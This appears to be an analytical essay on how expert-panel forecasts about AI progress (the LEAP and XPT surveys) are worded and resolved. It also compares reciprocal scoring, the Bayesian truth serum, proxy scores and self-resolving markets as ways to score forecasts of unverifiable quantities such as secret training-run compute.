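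In December 2030 the institute will ask the panel, "Which scenario best matches the level of AI capabilities progress to date?" The percentage of panelists who choose each scenario will resolve the forecasts. Murphy and colleagues call this result "ground truth", presumably because anyone can count the votes. The resolution is still intersubjective, because it depends only on the panel's opinion of which scenario came closest.

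On average, the experts expected 23% of panelists to choose "rapid" and 28% to choose "slow", which leaves about 49% for "moderate". The median answer for "rapid" was 20%, and the middle half of the answers ran from 10% to 30%.

### What an expected share of 23% can mean

In the first version of their report, Murphy and colleagues wrote that the average expert saw a "23% chance" that the world in 2030 would be closest to the rapid scenario. But the experts had predicted the percentage of panel members who would choose that scenario. An expected share is the average of the possible shares, each weighted by its probability, so very different beliefs can produce the same expected share.

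| What the forecaster believes | Expected share for "rapid" | Chance of a majority for "rapid" |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 23% of panelists will choose it | 23% | 0% |
| The panel will be unanimous, with a 23% chance that it chooses "rapid" | 23% | 23% |
| There is a 45% chance that 51% choose it, and otherwise nobody does | 23% | 45% |

An expected share of 23% for "rapid" is compatible with any chance of a majority from zero to just under 46%. The upper limit is 0.23 ÷ 0.5, because every outcome with a majority adds more than half its probability to the expected share. With three options, "rapid" could also be the most common choice with little more than a third of the votes, so its chance of being the most common choice could be anything up to about 69%.

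None of these forecasters has said how likely rapid progress is. The first forecaster might be certain that it will happen but expect most of the panel not to recognise it. As a probability, the 23% is only the chance that a panelist picked at random in 2030 will choose "rapid".

The scoring rule also affects which number a forecaster should report. LEAP scores single-number forecasts by squared error, so the best report is the mean of the forecaster's probability distribution. Under absolute error, it would be the median. The forecaster who expects unanimity would then answer 0%, because a panel with no votes for "rapid" is the more likely outcome.

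### The criticism and the correction

The institute released the report on 10 November 2025. Four days later, Bouchard (2025) objected in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* that even the slow scenario assumed a great deal of progress, including household robots that can load a dishwasher. A respondent who expected less still had to choose one of the three scenarios. The institute agreed to clarify that the result was about the best match among them. Bouchard then questioned whether the percentages were probabilities, and the pseudonymous writer titotal took up that argument with the institute.

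In an article that December, titotal separated three questions that the report had run together:

1. How likely is rapid progress?
2. How likely is "rapid" to be the panel's most common choice?
3. What percentage of the panel will choose "rapid"?

Suppose a forecaster gives rapid progress a 23% chance and thinks the panel has a 90% chance of choosing "rapid" if progress is rapid and a 20% chance if it isn't. By the formula above, their answer to the second question is 36%. If the 90% and 20% are instead the shares of the panel expected to choose "rapid" in each case, the overall expected share is also 36%.

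Under the same assumptions about the panel, the published expected share of 23% implies only a 4% belief in rapid progress. Nobody knows what the experts actually assumed about their colleagues, so 4% is no better an estimate of their belief than 23%, but the calculation shows that the expected share and the belief can differ widely.

The institute corrected the report and its online announcement to say that the average expert thinks "23% of LEAP panelists will say" the world is closest to the rapid scenario. This wording matches the question, but titotal thinks many respondents probably answered one of the simpler questions instead. The full text was three and a half pages long, mostly describing the scenarios, and didn't end with a reminder of what to predict. The superforecaster David Mathers said he had misread it. If everyone had misread it as a question about their own beliefs, the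 original wording, "23% chance", would have been correct by accident.

Ezra Karger, a co-author of the report, replied that it had five main findings, each supported by several pieces of evidence, and that the error did not affect them much. That is fair, but the 23% was one of three results that Murphy and colleagues compared with the predictions of AI company leaders, and the only one about AI capabilities in general. Readers needed the experts' own beliefs to make that comparison.

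*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) later described nearly the same three scenarios as LEAP and asked respondents directly for their own probability of each. The average economist gave 61.4% to moderate or rapid progress. LEAP's experts had expected about 72% of panelists to choose one of those two. The difference in question wording may explain part of the gap, but the two studies also surveyed different people at different times.

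### A majority vote and a single philosopher

In LEAP's eighth wave, in April and May 2026, respondents gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half of LEAP panelists will agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median was 80% among both experts and superforecasters. If such agreement comes, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

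This form avoids the confusion over the 23%, because a majority either happens or doesn't. But the year is easy to misread, since it leaves out the 20% chance that a majority never agrees. The experts' conditional forecasts put a 25% chance on agreement by 2039 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying by 80% gives rough overall chances of 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. The overall chance therefore passes 50% in the late 2050s, not in 2050. (These are medians of separate answers, so the multiplication is only approximate.)

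The Forecasting Research Institute defines AGI in two different ways. In the main text, the system must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. In a footnote, it must outperform the top human on the vast majority of such tasks. A panel could agree that a system meets the first definition years before any system meets the second.

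Participants in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) predicted whether Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for his work on the dangers of advanced AI, would affirm that AGI exists, so the answer depended on one person. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) gives the median forecasts.

| Forecasters | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 1% | 20.5% | 74.8% |
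| All experts | 3% | 45.5% | 85% |
| AI specialists | 9% | 46% | 87% |

With a panel of one, the share that agrees is either 0% or 100%, so the expected share equals the probability of agreement. But the resolution then depends on Bostrom's standards and availability. He was born in 1973, so the forecasts for 2100 depend heavily on what happens to the question if he can no longer answer. The AI specialists' figures come from only five people, and the spread of their estimates roughly tripled during the tournament.

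The superforecasters' answers about Bostrom are hard to reconcile with their answers about AGI itself. In a survey after the tournament, their median probability of AGI by 2070 was 13%, lower than the 20.5% they had given for Bostrom affirming by 2050 that AGI exists. They may have expected him to accept a weaker system than the survey's definition, which required AI to be a cheap and full substitute for human labour or to transform the world as profoundly. But Hadshar also found that forecasters contradicted themselves within the survey, and the organisers didn't reward accuracy in it. Using the Bostrom forecasts as forecasts of AGI would have given a much earlier date than the superforecasters gave when asked directly.

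### Why organisers ask such questions anyway

As with Open Philanthropy's resolution council, the main advantage of using a panel is a guaranteed answer. No dataset will show whether AI progress was "rapid", and without an answer the institute can't tell which forecasters predicted well. The alternative is to ask for opinions and leave them unscored, as LEAP did with a question about how AI's impact by 2040 will compare with that of past technologies. The institute considered the question too subjective to resolve and offered ten $200 prizes for the best explanations instead.

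Asking people to predict what others will say can also make them more candid. An employee of an AI company may not want to say that progress is slowing, but may be willing to predict that colleagues will say so. A commenter on titotal's article pointed out that survey researchers often use third-person questions for this reason. This is plausible, but LEAP's results don't show whether such questions made its panel more candid.

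Karger offered a related defence. Even if a stubborn panelist called Bob will say "rapid" whatever happens, his prediction of what his peers will say is still useful, and the institute can reward him for getting it right. titotal answered that one number can't separate Bob's view of AI from his view of the panel. A forecast of 50% could come from someone who trusts the panel and is unsure about progress, or from someone who thinks the panel will answer at random. This objection seems decisive against asking only what the panel will say, but not against asking that alongside a direct question.

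### What can change before the panel votes

The meaning of the options may change over time. People already disagree about how close current AI is to the slow scenario. One of the report's authors said some people thought it had already arrived, while Bouchard put the chance of its capabilities existing by the end of 2030 well below one in a thousand. As people get used to better systems, they may also expect more before they call progress "rapid", so the vote for that option could fall even if AI progressed exactly as the scenario described.

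Deference is a greater risk when few panelists can judge the evidence themselves. If most of them adopt the view of a few prominent colleagues, a forecaster can do well by predicting that view. Panelists who forecast the panel's result can also influence it with their own votes. One vote moves the share by 20 percentage points on a panel of five, but by only 0.3 points on a panel of 339.

The panel's membership will change too. The number of experts completing the survey fell by 23% between the first and second waves, but by only 4% between the second and third. In total, 264 experts and superforecasters completed both the first and eighth surveys. Departures can reverse a majority without anyone changing their mind. Suppose 60 of 100 panelists think AGI exists and 40 don't. If half of the 60 and a tenth of the 40 leave, only 30 of the remaining 66 panelists, or 45%, think AGI exists.

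The scenario question has a clause for changes to the panel, but it leaves doubt about who will vote. Forecasters were told that the panel was 40% computer scientists, 10% economists, 15% industry experts and 35% policy specialists. If the composition changes significantly, or the panel no longer exists, the institute will recruit a new one in those proportions. In the first report, the proportions were already different, at 22%, 20%, 22% and 35%. The institute also planned LEAP as a three-year project, which would end before the vote. Murphy and colleagues found only small differences between the groups' forecasts, so the mix of professions may matter little, and could matter less than which people leave within each group.

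### A better question about the largest training run

Suppose the institute asked LEAP panelists in mid-2028 whether any run had reached 10^27 FLOP by the end of 2027. A forecaster is 70% sure that one will. If one does, they see an even chance that good evidence comes out before the vote. They expect 95% of panelists to say Yes with good evidence and 45% without it. If no run reaches the threshold, they expect 20% to say Yes by mistake.

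| What the forecaster is asked for | Honest answer |
|---|---|
| The chance that a run reaches 10^27 FLOP | 70% |
| The percentage of panelists who will say that one did | 55% |
| The chance that a majority will say so | 35% |

Only the first of these is correctly described as "the chance of a 10^27 run", although a newspaper report that described any of them that way would sound equally plausible.

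LEAP would also be the wrong panel for this question. Most of its members have no special knowledge of chips or data centres, and many would probably repeat the largest figure they had seen from Epoch AI. If Epoch AI had no estimate for the year's biggest models, the vote would mostly reflect Epoch AI's published figures. A small panel of specialists that examined the evidence before voting would do better.

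Unlike "rapid progress", a training run has a true size, so the panel's opinion should be a fallback. LEAP already works this way on some other subjects. For the share of American work hours assisted by generative AI, the institute will use a published study if there is one, and otherwise the panelists will estimate the current value.

For the largest training run, a good design would separate the fact from the panel's judgement of it:

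1. What is the probability that, by 31 December 2027, a developer will have completed a training run of at least 10^27 FLOP? Count the pre-training and post-training of one model, released or not, but not the training of any teacher model.
2. On 30 June 2028, five named specialists will each estimate the size of the largest such run. What is the probability that their median estimate will be at least 10^27 FLOP?
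3. What would your answer to question 2 be if you knew that such a run had taken place? What would it be if you knew that none had?

This adapts a set of questions that titotal proposed for LEAP. The specialists should receive the definition in question 1 word for word, so that its meaning doesn't change, and the criteria should name a substitute for each specialist. Question 2 is answered on a fixed date, while a developer's disclosure could settle question 1 even years later.

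The third question lets the organiser check the other two against each other. If the forecaster in the example expects the specialists to need the same good evidence, the forecaster would answer 70% to the first question, 35% to the second, and 50% and 0% to the third. These answers fit the formula, since 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.35. If a forecaster's answers don't fit, the survey software can point this out while the forecaster can still correct them, a check that LEAP's respondents did not have.

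## Scoring forecasts when no answer can be established

If a developer never publishes the size of a training run, Epoch AI has no estimate for it, and the organiser can't find specialists whom forecasters would trust to work one out, the organiser can annul the question. But then forecasters gain nothing from having thought carefully about it. The organiser can reward careful forecasters only by comparing each forecast with other people's forecasts.

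The simplest scheme pays two people more the closer their forecasts are to each other. As Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023) point out in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, paying for agreement draws out only common knowledge. Someone who has found a permit for a new data centre gains nothing by using it in their forecast if the other person hasn't seen it. Researchers have proposed several ways to address this problem.

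### Predicting another group's median

In reciprocal scoring, an organiser divides skilled forecasters into two separate groups and rewards each person for predicting the other group's median. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) argues that if the other group's members have strong records, the best way to predict their median is to research the question itself.

The main weakness of rewarding forecasters for matching each other is that they can agree on a number without doing the work to estimate it. For example, three forecasters might be asked how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and win a prize if they all give the same number. Serious modelling would produce 500 million, a quick web search 100 million, and writing down zero takes no work. Agreement on any of these numbers is stable, because nobody gains by changing their forecast alone. If everyone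 knows that one of the three always does the serious modelling, the other two have to do it as well to match her. This assumes that everyone who does the modelling arrives at the same number.

Karger and his co-authors tested the method in June 2021 on 1,284 people from an online survey platform. Each person forecast ten quantities for 30 June, such as the oil price, COVID-19 cases in India and the temperature in New York. One group competed for $100 prizes based on the real outcomes, and another for the same prizes based on closeness to the forecasts of 17 superforecasters. In a control group, the prizes went to people drawn at random. The table gives median errors in standard deviations from the control group's average, so lower is better.

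| Group | Error of central forecasts | Error of all five percentiles | Median time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | −0.34 | −0.32 | 37 |
| Scored on outcomes | −0.53 | −0.61 | 41 |
| Reciprocal scoring | −0.52 | −0.51 | 44 |
| Superforecasters | −0.87 | −0.82 | 135 |

Reciprocal scoring improved central forecasts about 95% as much as scoring people on outcomes did. When forecasters also had to state their uncertainty, it produced about two-thirds as much improvement, and the difference between the two groups was statistically significant (p = 0.03).

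These results are encouraging evidence that reciprocal scoring motivates effort, but weaker evidence that it would work for secret quantities. Participants had two advantages that forecasters of a secret training run would lack. The superforecasters whom the reciprocal group had to match were competing for a prize based on the real outcomes, so they had a reason to get the facts right. Participants also got a link to past data for every question.

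In the second study, Karger and colleagues scored two teams of forecasters only against each other. The teams, each with about a dozen accurate forecasters, spent two weeks in the summer of 2020 predicting US deaths from COVID-19, first as things stood and then under various policies, such as a mask mandate or school closures. The teams never communicated, but they ranked the policies in much the same order, with a correlation of 0.83 for deaths in 2020. Karger and colleagues also compared the rankings with later research and found partial support. For example, the forecasters expected little from a ban on gatherings of more than 50 people, which fits a later European study, but they ranked a stay-at-home order first among single policies, although the later evidence for it was weaker.

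The forecasts of total deaths could be checked directly. The median forecast for 2020 was 280,000, but the actual number was just under 379,000. For 2021 it was about 110,000, but nearly 317,000 people had died by the end of September. So two independent teams of excellent forecasters can agree closely about the relative merits of policies while both are far too optimistic about the total.

Most participants seem to have answered honestly. Of the 19 who completed a survey afterwards, 12 said they had always reported their exact beliefs. The other seven said they had sometimes reported something else, but estimated the difference at only about 15% on average.

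The Forecasting Research Institute used reciprocal scoring for long-run questions in its 2022 tournament because it couldn't wait until 2050 or 2100 to award prizes. Three months before the tournament opened, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) had argued in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* for adding such scores to accuracy scores, not for replacing them. The tournament's question about the cost of the largest AI experiment shows why accuracy scores are still necessary. A participant who exactly predicted the superforecasters' median of about $300 million for 2050 would get a perfect reciprocal score, and one who expected billions would score badly, even though Grok 4 has probably already cost more than $300 million.

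### The Bayesian truth serum

Drazen Prelec of MIT published the Bayesian truth serum in 2004, a method for scoring answers that can't be checked, such as whether someone has ever exaggerated a tax deduction. Each respondent answers the question and predicts what percentage of the group will give each answer. An answer earns a high score if it is more common than the group predicted.

With equal weight on the two parts, a respondent's score is

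score = ln(x ÷ y) + Σ x_k × ln(p_k ÷ x_k)

x is the share of the group that gave the same answer as the respondent, and y is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions for that answer. The sum covers all possible answers, where p_k is the share the respondent predicted for answer k and x_k is the actual share. The sum is highest when the respondent's predictions match the actual shares.

Suppose 100 specialists say whether they believe a training run passed 10^27 FLOP. Forty say Yes, and each predicts that 50% of the group will say Yes. Sixty say No, and each predicts that 20% of the group will say Yes.

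| Answer | Actual share | Geometric mean of predictions | Score for the answer | Score for the prediction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 40% | 29% | 0.33 | −0.02 | 0.31 |
| No | 60% | 66% | −0.10 | −0.10 | −0.20 |

The minority answer wins because the group underestimated how common it was. The respondents couldn't have known beforehand which answer would win, and each had a reason to answer honestly. Someone who believes Yes expects half the group to agree, but also expects the people who believe No to predict a lower figure. The group's average prediction should then be below 50%, which would make Yes surprisingly common. Someone who believes No can reason the same way about No.

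Honesty is an equilibrium under this scoring rule, meaning that each respondent gets the best expected score by answering honestly if the others do too. The proof assumes that the group is large enough that one person barely affects the percentages. It also assumes that everyone starts from the same prior belief and treats their own opinion as evidence about others' opinions, so people who share an opinion should make identical predictions. In *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum*, Weaver and Prelec (2013) concede that no actual data set is likely to satisfy these assumptions, and that the method has other equilibria in which people don't tell the truth.

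The truth serum still worked fairly well in their experiments. In the first, 133 people said which of 72 names and terms they recognised, without being told that a third were made up. Some participants competed for $25 prizes based on their truth serum scores, while others could win the same amount at random. Those competing on their scores claimed to recognise fewer of the fakes but about as many of the real items. The effect was larger when the experimenters also offered everyone ten cents for each item they claimed to know.

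This is good evidence that the method discourages bluffing. But people know whether they recognize a brand name, whereas a forecaster can be honest about a training run and still be wrong.

### Scoring against a proxy

A proxy score replaces the outcome in an ordinary scoring formula with an estimate that is available sooner. Witkowski, Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Proper Proxy Scoring Rules*, developed the idea partly so that organisers could give more weight to accurate forecasters without waiting for events to happen. With the Brier score, a forecast p and a proxy c give

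proxy score = (p − c)^2

If a forecaster believes the probability is q and expects the proxy to equal q on average, reporting p gives an expected score of (p − q)^2 plus the variance of the proxy. The forecaster can't affect the variance, so the best report is q. An imprecise proxy therefore preserves the incentive to report honestly, as long as it is unbiased.

Scoring against a proxy can even have an advantage over scoring against the truth when there are few questions. Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening, and one forecaster says 70% while another says 50%. The second forecaster will get the better Brier score 30% of the time, when the event doesn't happen. Against a proxy of 65%, the first forecaster gets the better score whatever happens, 0.0025 compared with 0.0225. This may be why Witkowski and colleagues, using data from a large geopolitical forecasting tournament, found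 proxy scores competitive with ordinary ones for small numbers of questions.

ForecastBench, which compares the forecasts of AI systems with those of people, uses a proxy in this way. It takes some of its questions from prediction markets and forecasting platforms, and until one of these questions resolves, it scores each forecast against the crowd's latest forecast. Suppose an AI system forecasts 80% when the crowd is at 60%. If the crowd later moves to 75%, the system scores 0.0025, while a system that had copied the crowd scores 0.0225. If the crowd stays at 60%, the first system scores 0.04 and the second gets a perfect 0.

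Scoring forecasts against the crowd's forecast is a reasonable stopgap on a platform where most questions eventually resolve, because the outcome can replace the crowd's forecast later. If a training run stays secret, forecasts about it would only ever be scored against the crowd's.

### Markets that resolve themselves

Srinivasan and colleagues designed a market in which the last participant's forecast stands in for the answer. Forecasters arrive one at a time, see all the earlier forecasts and give their own. After each forecast there is a small chance that the market closes. The last few participants get a flat fee, and everyone before them is paid according to how far they moved the market towards the final forecast:

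payment = r × ln(p ÷ m) + (1 − r) × ln((1 − p) ÷ (1 − m))

Here m is the forecast just before the participant's own, p is the participant's forecast and r is the final forecast. Someone who moves the market from 40% to 60% earns 0.16 if it ends at 70% and loses 0.08 if it goes back to 40%. Repeating the previous forecast always earns zero, so nobody earns anything if everyone copies, which is an improvement on simply paying participants for agreement.

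The final forecaster has seen the most information, which makes their forecast a plausible substitute for the truth. However, the proof that honesty is an equilibrium needs five assumptions:

1. Everyone is rational and indifferent to risk, and knows that the others are too.
2. Everyone starts with the same prior belief.
3. Different pieces of evidence lead to different forecasts, so that others can work out what a forecaster has seen.
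4. The forecasters' private evidence is independent once the true answer is given.
5. Every forecaster's evidence is worth at least some minimum amount, and none of it is conclusive.

The fifth assumption requires a minimum number of people between a forecaster and the end of the market. If each person's private evidence points to the right answer 80% of the time, then by Srinivasan and colleagues' formula, 21 later forecasters are needed to keep an honest person's expectation of the final forecast within one percentage point of their own belief. If the evidence is right only 60% of the time, 149 are needed. Few questions about AI training attract that many people with evidence of their own.

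Nobody seems to have tested self-resolving markets properly, and Srinivasan and colleagues call such tests the most important next step. The survey *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) describes a market on whether scientific findings would replicate, which the researchers resolved at its final prices because the replications were taking too long. The market had predicted 75% of the outcomes correctly. But the traders had expected real results to decide their bets, so their accuracy is no evidence that a self-resolving market works. In an ordinary market, nothing ties the price to the facts if traders know from the start that only the final price matters.

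### When everyone reads the same estimate

Epoch AI's mid-2025 estimate of 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4.5, which it later raised about sixfold, is a good test of these methods. Suppose a group had forecast at the time whether the run took at least 10^26 FLOP. Forecasters who trusted the published estimate to within a factor of ten would have put the probability at 37%. An analyst who multiplied the likely number of chips by the length of the run would have put it at about 98%. The table assumes that nearly everyone relied on the published estimate.

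| Forecaster | Forecast | Score against the group's median | Brier score if the run passed 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relied on the published figure | 37% | 0 | 0.40 |
| Counted chips and days | 98% | 0.37 | 0.0004 |

Lower scores are better in both columns. The organiser would see almost perfect agreement and penalise the one person who had done better work. An analyst who understood this could get a perfect score by reporting 37%. The distortion is smaller if forecasters care about being right as well as about the prize, as Karger and colleagues assume. If the analyst cared equally about both, the best report would be about 68%, halfway between the two forecasts.

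Their model also assumes that each forecaster gets a separate signal, with errors that cancel out across the group. That assumption fails here because a mistake in the published estimate affects every forecaster, which biases the crowd's forecast and makes that forecast an unsuitable proxy.

The Bayesian truth serum fails for a different reason, which is that it rewards answers that are more common than the group predicted, and an honest answer based on rare information may be less common. Suppose 99 people in a group of 100 answer No because of the published figure and predict that 2% will say Yes. The remaining analyst has counted the chips and believes Yes, but knows that almost nobody else has counted them, so this belief is not evidence that others share it. Before any points for predictions, a lone Yes scores about −0.69, while a dishonest No would score 0.02.

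If ten people had counted the chips and each predicted that 10% would say Yes, their answers would score about 1.4. The method can reward an informed minority if it is larger than the others expected, but ten people who all believed a false rumour would get the same score.

Self-resolving markets can still work when an estimate has been published, as long as forecasters also have independent evidence. If the estimate is all they have, the first forecast uses up all the information, and the fifth assumption fails. If they have read ten articles that all repeat Epoch AI's number, the fourth assumption fails, and the market's forecast may become more confident with each repetition.

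The analyst has a better chance in this market than under the other methods, because later participants can see the jump to 98% and respond to it. The analyst earns 0.75 if they believe it and the market ends at 95%, but loses 1.81 if they ignore it and the market returns to 37%. In the theory, everyone knows how good each person's evidence is, but in practice a jump based on satellite images looks the same as one based on gossip unless forecasters also publish their reasons.

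### Separate evidence and questions that do resolve

Karger and colleagues respond to the problem of private information by pointing out that if each member of a 50-person team has an independent 10% chance of finding a fact, the whole team has only a 0.5% chance of missing it. A forecaster who has found the fact should therefore expect the other team to know it too. This reasoning works for an obscure newspaper article, but not for a developer's internal records. If each person's chance is 1%, the whole team misses the fact 61% of the time. Even if one person finds it, they have to persuade enough teammates to move the median.

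Another remedy is to use several reference groups with different evidence. Karger and colleagues suggest having more than two teams, and discuss a proposal to judge forecasters on how well they predict the views of each of four schools of thought about China. For training compute, one group could work from satellite images and electricity permits and another from benchmark scores. If the first group said 98% about GPT-4.5 and the second said 37%, the analyst and a forecaster who had trusted Epoch AI would get the same average score of 0.19. Better evidence would no longer be penalised, but it would not be rewarded either, and someone who reported the midpoint would beat them both. The organiser would still see that the two kinds of evidence conflict, which would be useful.

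Mixing in questions that do resolve does more to keep forecasters honest, especially if they can't tell in advance which ones those will be. Suppose a forecaster believes q, expects the group's median to be m, and sees a probability v that the truth will come out and decide the score. If the organiser uses the median otherwise, the best report is

v × q + (1 − v) × m

The analyst should report about 68% if there is an even chance of disclosure, but only 43% if the chance is 10%. Forecasters know that Meta used to publish its training compute and that OpenAI doesn't, so v will be lowest for the runs that people most want to know about. Resolved questions can also show whose forecasts belong in the reference group, which is one reason to combine the two kinds of score, as Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock propose.

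As with forecasts of a panel, an organiser can avoid much of the distortion by also asking for a personal forecast. The analyst would give 98% as a personal forecast and 37% for the group's median, and the organiser would pay only for the forecast of the median. The analyst would then have no financial reason to lie about the personal forecast, but none to research it either. A prize for the best written explanation, like the ones LEAP offered, could pay for some of that research. The organiser should also keep the personal forecasts in case the figure comes out years later.

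For a run that may stay secret, this combination is probably the best an organiser can do. The first of the 2021 experiments gives reason to expect that such prizes will make people work harder and forecast more accurately than if nothing depended on their answers. The organiser can then publish the group's median as a record of what informed people believed on a certain date, but shouldn't use it to resolve the question. In the GPT-4.5 example, resolving by the median would have given the best scores to everyone who relied on the old figure.
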